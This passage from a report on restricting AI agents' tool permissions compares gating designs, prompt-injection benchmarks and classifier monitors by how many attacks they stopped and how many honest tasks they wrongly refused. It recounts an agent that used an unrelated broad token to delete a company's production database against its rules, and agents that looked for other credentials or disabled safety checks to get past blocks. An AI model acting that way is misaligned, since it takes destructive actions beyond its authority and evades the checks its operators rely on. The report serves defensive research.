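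There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds more than one minimal set for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services and for about 30% or more on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365. These sets always allow different operations. MiniScope chooses between them by counting methods, but one method that sends money can do more harm than ten that read a calendar. A company could assign its own weights to operations, but it would then have to decide which ones it considers most dangerous.

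### AgentCap: a new permission for every call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and has the agent obtain a separate permission for each tool call. The design uses capabilities, which are signed digital tokens that each allow one kind of action. In the sample policy for a bank, each token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and is good for one payment.

To pay the bakery, the agent proposes the payment and states its purpose, such as paying a bill. AgentCap issues a token only if the request passes seven checks:

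1. AgentCap has not shut the agent off for earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested action is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the payee, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the stated purpose for this action.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds the permissions that must come first. In the sample policy, it must be able to check the balance before it can pay.
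7. The new permission would not create a forbidden combination with those it already holds.

The agent presents the token with its call, and a separate gateway checks it again before the payment tool runs. The gateway verifies the signature, checks that the token is within its time limit, has uses left and hasn't been revoked, and confirms that the agent, action and resource match. A token for paying bills can't authorise anything else. If the agent passes its authority to a second agent, the action and resource stay the same, and the time limit and number of uses can't increase.

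The third check provides most of the protection against forged invoices. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as the text of an email. AgentCap refuses a payment if the payee's account appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the account also appears in the user's request. The fourth check is weaker because it relies on the model's own description of its purpose, and a deceived model will describe a theft as paying a bill.

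In tests, AgentCap sharply reduced the number of successful attacks. But Suresh and Gao acknowledge that it can't make up for a policy that trusts the wrong source. If the company marked the supplier list as trusted and let staff update it from emails, a forged change of bank details would pass. The sample rule also covers only the payee, so a real supplier's invoice with an extra zero in the amount could get through.

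The trust score can hinder honest work. It starts at 0.8, and each refusal or suspicious result cuts it by 30%, to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. By default, the agent loses its power to change anything after the second cut and is shut off after the third. The sample rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so with these settings a single mistaken refusal would stop all payments until 79 normal results had raised the score back to that level. A company would want to adjust these numbers before relying on the system.

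The table sets the company's four payment limits against the rules that each design offers.

| Limit | Progent | MiniScope | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payees only | Yes | No | Yes, if the list is a trusted source |
| At most €2,000 each | Yes | No | The policy language has no rule for amounts |
| At most 20 a day | No, it checks one call at a time | No | No, it limits the uses of each token but not the number of tokens |
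| Expires nightly | Not by the clock | Only if the session ends | Tokens expire, but the agent can request more at night |

None of the three designs would guarantee the €40,000 maximum on its own. The simplest fix is to have the bank or payment service enforce the limits on amount, daily count and hours, since every payment passes through it. The company could then use one of the designs to check that each payment fits the request.

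A limit on the total is easy to enforce for money but much harder for information. An agent with permission to read a calendar, a contact list and an inbox may combine them to work out something that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that uses an agent's task to limit what it may learn in total.

### A narrow task and a broad credential: PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on, with no attacker involved.

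*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an incident with Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't work, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its job.

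Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising it could also delete data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

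The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. But the deletion happened despite the rules, which supports Crane's conclusion that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

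Railway's response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account and reports that Railway later recovered the data. Crane had complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, including tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

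A token limited to the staging environment would have saved the database, but this token was for managing the domains of PocketOS's services and may well have needed access to production. A token limited to production might still have been able to delete the volume. The job needed a token limited by operation, one that could change domains and nothing else. Of the four kinds of token Abdelwahab describes, only the one for outside apps that act on a user's behalf has such detailed permissions.

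Progent, MiniScope and AgentCap check only the calls that pass through them. The PocketOS agent could run commands on a computer where a powerful token was stored, so it could contact Railway directly. None of these systems would have received the request unless it also controlled those commands. Similarly, the invoice agent's €40,000 limit would not constrain the agent if it could open a file containing the bank's master password. A reviewer has to list every credential the agent can reach, including those that nobody meant it to use.

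Railway already delayed deletions made on its website for 48 hours so that users could undo them. It has since applied the same delay to deletion commands sent by software, which limits the damage even when a broad token falls into the wrong hands. The company with the invoice agent could ask its bank for a similar delay, such as holding each payment until the next morning. The largest possible loss would still be €40,000, but the bookkeeper could cancel the payments before the money left.

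### Who should set and enforce the limits

At least four parties could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent, Railway issued the token, and PocketOS left it in a file. The Frontier Model Forum, in its brief of 3 June 2026, calls agent security a shared responsibility and describes what each kind of party can do:

- **Developers** of models should assess the likely uses of their models and train them to resist prompt injection.
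- **Deployers**, who offer the agent to users, can isolate it, give it the least privilege it needs, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs.
- **Tool providers** supply the tools and surrounding software that others build into agents.
- **Third parties**, such as shops and websites that the agent deals with, may be able to detect how much authority it has.
- **Users** decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant or withdraw.

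The brief recommends placing firm limits on tools and actions outside the agent's reasoning, where text that the agent reads can't override them. For high-risk uses, it also passes on a rule of thumb that a deployer should remove at least one of three capabilities that together make an agent much more dangerous: seeing private data, reading material from strangers and communicating with the outside world. The invoice agent has all three, if payments count as communication, and it can't do its job without reading invoices. Its deployer can partly follow the rule by restricting outside communication, so that the agent pays only known accounts and sends no email.

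The Frontier Model Forum favours human confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that users who approve requests without reading them create only an illusion of oversight. It also sees promise in granting permissions only when a task needs them and withdrawing them straight afterwards. This works poorly for recurring jobs, such as paying invoices.

The brief is guidance from an industry body, so it isn't binding, and it doesn't settle who must act when several parties could. For the invoice agent, a sensible division of responsibility would depend on what each party knows and who can refuse a payment. The company knows its suppliers and its usual spending, so it should set the limits. The bank can refuse a payment whatever the agent has read, so it should enforce the limits on amounts and the daily total. The bookkeeper should decide on exceptions, using a request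 that shows the account, the amount and the email that prompted the payment. If the bank offers only a credential that can empty the account, the company should not give it to the agent.

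## Checking that an agent's permissions hold under attack

Testers can find out whether an agent's permissions work before an attacker does. They first give the agent ordinary tasks and count how many it completes. Then they plant an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an invoice or a web page, and repeat the tasks. The attack success rate is the share of these repeat runs in which the agent follows the planted instruction. Testers need both figures, because an agent with no tools would resist nearly every attack but complete almost no tasks.

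### AgentDojo

Many researchers use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a bank, a travel service, the chat program Slack, and an office with email, calendars and files. The agent has 97 legitimate tasks across these settings, and each setting gives it between 11 and 28 tools. Testers combine the tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a particular account, to create several hundred test runs under attack.

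*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a logged run in which a user asked an agent who else was invited to a networking event and what their email addresses were. The event's calendar description contained planted instructions to email a stranger. The user's request required only calendar and contact lookups, but the agent, which had no defences, sent the email.

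After each run, a program usually checks the state of the simulated world, such as whether money has reached the attacker's account. This makes the score objective, but it leaves out any harm other than the attacker's stated goal.

### Agents with no gate

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, tested agents with 122 real tools, rather than simulated ones, from ten services for managing cloud computers, databases, files and email. Their software generated 100 honest requests and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason. Four models faced 500 combinations in each of two modes. Attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average when the agent chose each step as it went, and 79% when it wrote a plan first. Planning probably helps because a planted instruction is easier to notice when it doesn't fit the plan.

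These agents had no defence except the model's own judgement. The attacks were also carefully crafted, so the figures don't predict how often agents misuse their tools in ordinary work.

Instructing a model to be careful adds little protection. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. The models permitted 78% of the openly dangerous operations and 95% of the disguised ones. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

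### What the gates stopped

Several designs from autumn 2026 put a gate between the agent and its tools. Jing divides the work among four roles: a planner drafts an action, a gate approves or refuses it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translates a company's written policy into fixed rules and checks every tool call against them. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the effects of each call against the user's request and traces whether untrusted text or private data influenced the call. In Shavit's design, before the agent reads anything, a model lists the tools the task should need, and a program flags or blocks calls that depart from this list. AgentCap, described in the previous section, issues a separate permission for each call.

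| Design | Test | Attack success without and with the gate | Effect on honest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four roles (Jing) | 313 computer operations | 98.3% → 7.7% | 11.1% wrongly refused |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | AgentDojo's bank | 46.5% → 0% | Completed: 79.2% → 70.8% |
| PACE (Li and colleagues) | AgentDojo, worst type of attack, a GPT-5.6 model | 100% → 8.1% | Completed: 73.8% → 72.1% |
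| AgentCap (Suresh and Gao) | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | Completed: 7.2 points fewer |
| Plan audit (Shavit) | AgentDojo logs, GPT-4o | 45.7% → 3.3% | 40% had at least one call flagged |

Readers can't use the table to rank the designs, because the models, the attacks and what the tests measure all differ. Jing's test begins with a dangerous action already proposed, so it doesn't measure whether a model would propose one. Shavit replayed old logs and assumed that a blocked agent would give up, but a real agent might find another route to the attacker's goal or another way to finish the legitimate task.

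In Shavit's results, blocking every tool outside the plan by itself cut attack success from 45.7% to 10.2%. Adding limits on arguments, such as the recipient of an email, cut it to 5.5%, and also requiring the steps to happen in the planned order cut it to 3.3%. But the ordering requirement raised the share of legitimate tasks with a blocked call from 16% to 31%.

At least 15% of honest tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Shavit recovered some of these tasks by letting the agent read the user's own mail and files without a check. Without the ordering rule, this version blocked 8.8% of honest tasks, and 4.3% of attacks still reached their harmful step.

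In Jing's test, much of the protection came from the operating system's sandbox, which enforces limits on what a program can reach. Adding the sandbox cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 30.8% to 7.7%. Testing also revealed four faults that no design review had found. One early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could change the file after getting approval.

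### What the gates cost

The same kind of rule can block few honest tasks in one job and most of them in another. With NOMOS, the share of honest tasks completed fell by 5 percentage points on travel tasks, 8 on banking, 22.5 on office work and 76 on Slack, where it dropped from 90.5% to 14.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all of this difference to whether an honest task requires the agent to act on something it finds by reading. For example, a user might ask the agent to invite whoever a message mentions. The gate blocks the invitation because the user never named that person, and it would also do so if an attacker had written the message.

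Requests to pay bills raise the same problem. Yu and colleagues also tested Progent, which derives its rules from each request, on the banking tasks, where it cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the payee's account, so the derived rules couldn't restrict which account received the money.

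NOMOS stopped these attacks because its fixed rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. But it also refused a legitimate payment when the account number appeared only in the bill. The invoice agent would face the same problem with every new supplier, and in that design the bookkeeper decides whether to pay.

A gate that refuses too much can also end up providing no protection. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Operation, Different Permission* that frustrated users may switch it off or grant the agent broader permissions.

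### When the agent ignores the planted text

Zero successful attacks can mean that the gate blocked them or that the agent never attempted a forbidden action. In Shavit's pilot with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the planted text reached the agent in 20 runs. The agent never followed it, even without the audit, so the audit had no failures to prevent.

Twenty runs are enough to rule out only success rates above about 14% at the 95% confidence level. Other tests also show that a newer model isn't necessarily immune. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of Suresh and Gao's undefended runs, though they had turned its reasoning setting off. The worst type of attack succeeded every time against the GPT-5.6 model that Li and colleagues tested. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the settings and the attack.

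Yu and colleagues dealt with this by counting attempts. In 183 of 432 attacked banking runs with the gate, the agent tried to make a call containing the attacker's account or password. The gate refused all 183, which is much better evidence than a zero alone.

A fixed set of attacks doesn't test against an opponent who learns from failure. Li and colleagues tested 30 cases with a program that kept rewriting its attack. It eventually succeeded in 21 cases without a gate and in none with PACE. Zero successes in 30 cases is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11%. A person who had studied the gate might also do better than the program.

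### Harm inside the permissions

Some harmful actions pass every check because the rules allow them. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs with NOMOS, the agent paid someone already in the account's history. The planted text asked for a transfer that mentioned the account number of the user's recent dinner companion. In nearly all of these runs, the agent sent the money to the companion. The payments went through because the rule allows payments to past payees. AgentDojo recorded no successful attack because the attacker received nothing.

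With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250 of simulated money. Of that, $40,000 left in four payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues say that closing the gap would take a rule, which they haven't tested, linking each payment to a request for it.

These payees weren't part of the attack, so a user might well get the money back. The danger is greater if a past payee plants the text. The company with the invoice agent therefore has to consider dishonest suppliers on its own list as well as strangers.

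An agent can also send out sensitive information without violating its policy. In one travel run, the agent emailed the user's passport and credit-card numbers to an address the user named in the request. The policy prohibited sending such details to addresses the user had not named, so the email complied.

Even read permission can let an agent leak data. Shavit's decision to let reads through is safe only if harm comes solely from the agent writing or sending something. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the address the agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. When Shavit also let web fetches through unchecked, the share of attacks that reached their harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

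Some attacks need no tool. An attacker may plant text to get the agent to recommend a particular hotel, for example, and a gate on tool calls doesn't check what the agent tells its user. Four of the five attacks that succeeded against NOMOS on the travel tasks were of this kind.

A permission rule can match the wrong thing, as a weapon's target profile can. NOMOS allows the agent to delete a file if the user's request contains the file's number. In one run under attack, the user wanted file 11 deleted, and the gate refused. The agent then deleted file 1, which neither the user nor the attacker had asked for. The gate allowed this because the user's request included a numbered list, and the "1" in the list matched the file's number.

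The attacker succeeded in 134 of the 288 banking runs without NOMOS, compared with 8 diverted payments with it. Some of the eight may be a side effect of the gate, since an agent often tries something else after a refusal. The narrow permissions removed most of the risk in banking, but left a smaller risk of payments being diverted to payees already on the list.

### The confused deputy and the decoy

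The original confused deputy, in Hardy's 1988 paper, was a compiler that took a file name from one party and its permission to write from another. The system didn't check whether the party that named the file was allowed to write to it. One remedy is a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so a user without that right has no token to give the compiler. AgentCap's tokens apply this idea to tool calls.

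*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may pay a particular account or amount. In a demonstration with mock payments, LangChain's default software accepted a call that changed the payout account to the attacker's. A gate with a list of verified accounts refused the same call. Developers can add such a check themselves, but an agent built without one is exposed to the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its permissions.

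A decoy transmitter exploits an anti-radiation missile in a similar way. The missile works as designed, and its crew was authorized to launch it, but the opponent supplies the signal that guides it. In both cases the attacker needs access only to something the system will sense or read, not to the system itself.

An opponent usually deploys a decoy to draw the missile to something worthless. Someone who plants text in an invoice wants the agent to hand over something valuable, so the victim can lose much more than a munition. Planted text is also easy to copy, whereas each decoy is a piece of equipment that the missile may destroy.

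The defender of an agent has one advantage, because a gate such as AgentCap can check where an account number came from, while a missile's seeker can't tell who switched on a transmitter. Knowing the source doesn't help when the payee is genuine but the user never wanted to pay them. That case is more like the B-52 in 1991, when the radar was real but belonged to an aircraft on the missile's own side.

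### Fixed rules and classifiers

A gate that follows fixed rules decides consistently, usually within microseconds, and planted text can't change its rules. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful attacks in 1,320 runs with such a gate, and agents completed 64% to 91% of their tasks.

A mistaken rule is applied just as consistently as a correct one. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn an airline's and a shop's policies into rules, one policy clause required the agent to verify a customer's identity before any action. The resulting rule also blocked the lookups needed to verify identity, so the agent could do nothing. Without automatic checks on the rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not have worked.

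Rules can also match how an action looks instead of what it does. The gate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) stopped an agent from creating a harmless file because the file's contents resembled a destructive command.

For some jobs, nobody can write an adequate list of rules. A coding agent may need to run thousands of different commands, and whether one is acceptable can depend on what the user meant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore has an "auto mode" in which a language model decides whether to allow the riskier actions. This classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Its designers withhold everything else the agent has read so that planted text can't directly influence the decision. They also withhold the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for an action.

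Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A better description of dangerous commands wouldn't correct this error, because the error is about what the user agreed to.

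Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a comparison in which people caught far fewer dangerous commands than a classifier did. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one approval request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. All of this took place in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own projects. Even so, a company can't assume that its bookkeeper will read the fiftieth payment request as closely as the first.

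The classifier's miss rate depends on the cases that testers choose. It was 7% on attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against some of them. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harder test of 128 scenarios that varied the risk and the number of objects an action could affect. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%, and blocked 20% of acceptable actions. Some of the misses occurred because auto mode allows edits inside a project without running the classifier. Among the riskier actions that should have reached the classifier, the miss rate was still 70%.

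Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made 720 attempts to attack each of three recent Claude models in auto mode using planted instructions, and none succeeded. Auto mode's classifier contributed little to this result, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with auto mode off.

Adding a second classifier doesn't necessarily help. Jing and colleagues gave language models 1,215 access requests and compared their decisions with the correct ones. The best model wrongly approved one request. A second model, placed after it, removed that error but also rejected 171 requests that should have gone through. In another test, a smaller model failed to give a usable decision on about three-quarters of the requests. The system blocked all of these, so a tester who counted only blocked attacks could have mistaken the model's failures for strict enforcement.

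A fixed rule can enforce an exact limit, such as a payment cap or a list of accounts. A classifier is more useful for judging whether an action fits a loosely worded request, provided that fixed limits restrict the damage its mistakes can do.

### Agents that look for a way past

Agents sometimes try to get past a gate even when no attacker is involved. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a fixed gate refused one coding agent's forbidden request seven times. The agent had tried every credential it could find, and openly said so in its final message. The gate held, but at PocketOS an agent found a credential that worked.

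A planning agent may treat a limit as an obstacle to its task and look for a way round it, which a missile doesn't do. In two examples Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent whose login failed went looking for other credentials, and another retried a failed deployment with the safety check turned off. The company attributes such behaviour to overeagerness to finish the user's task, not to hostile aims.
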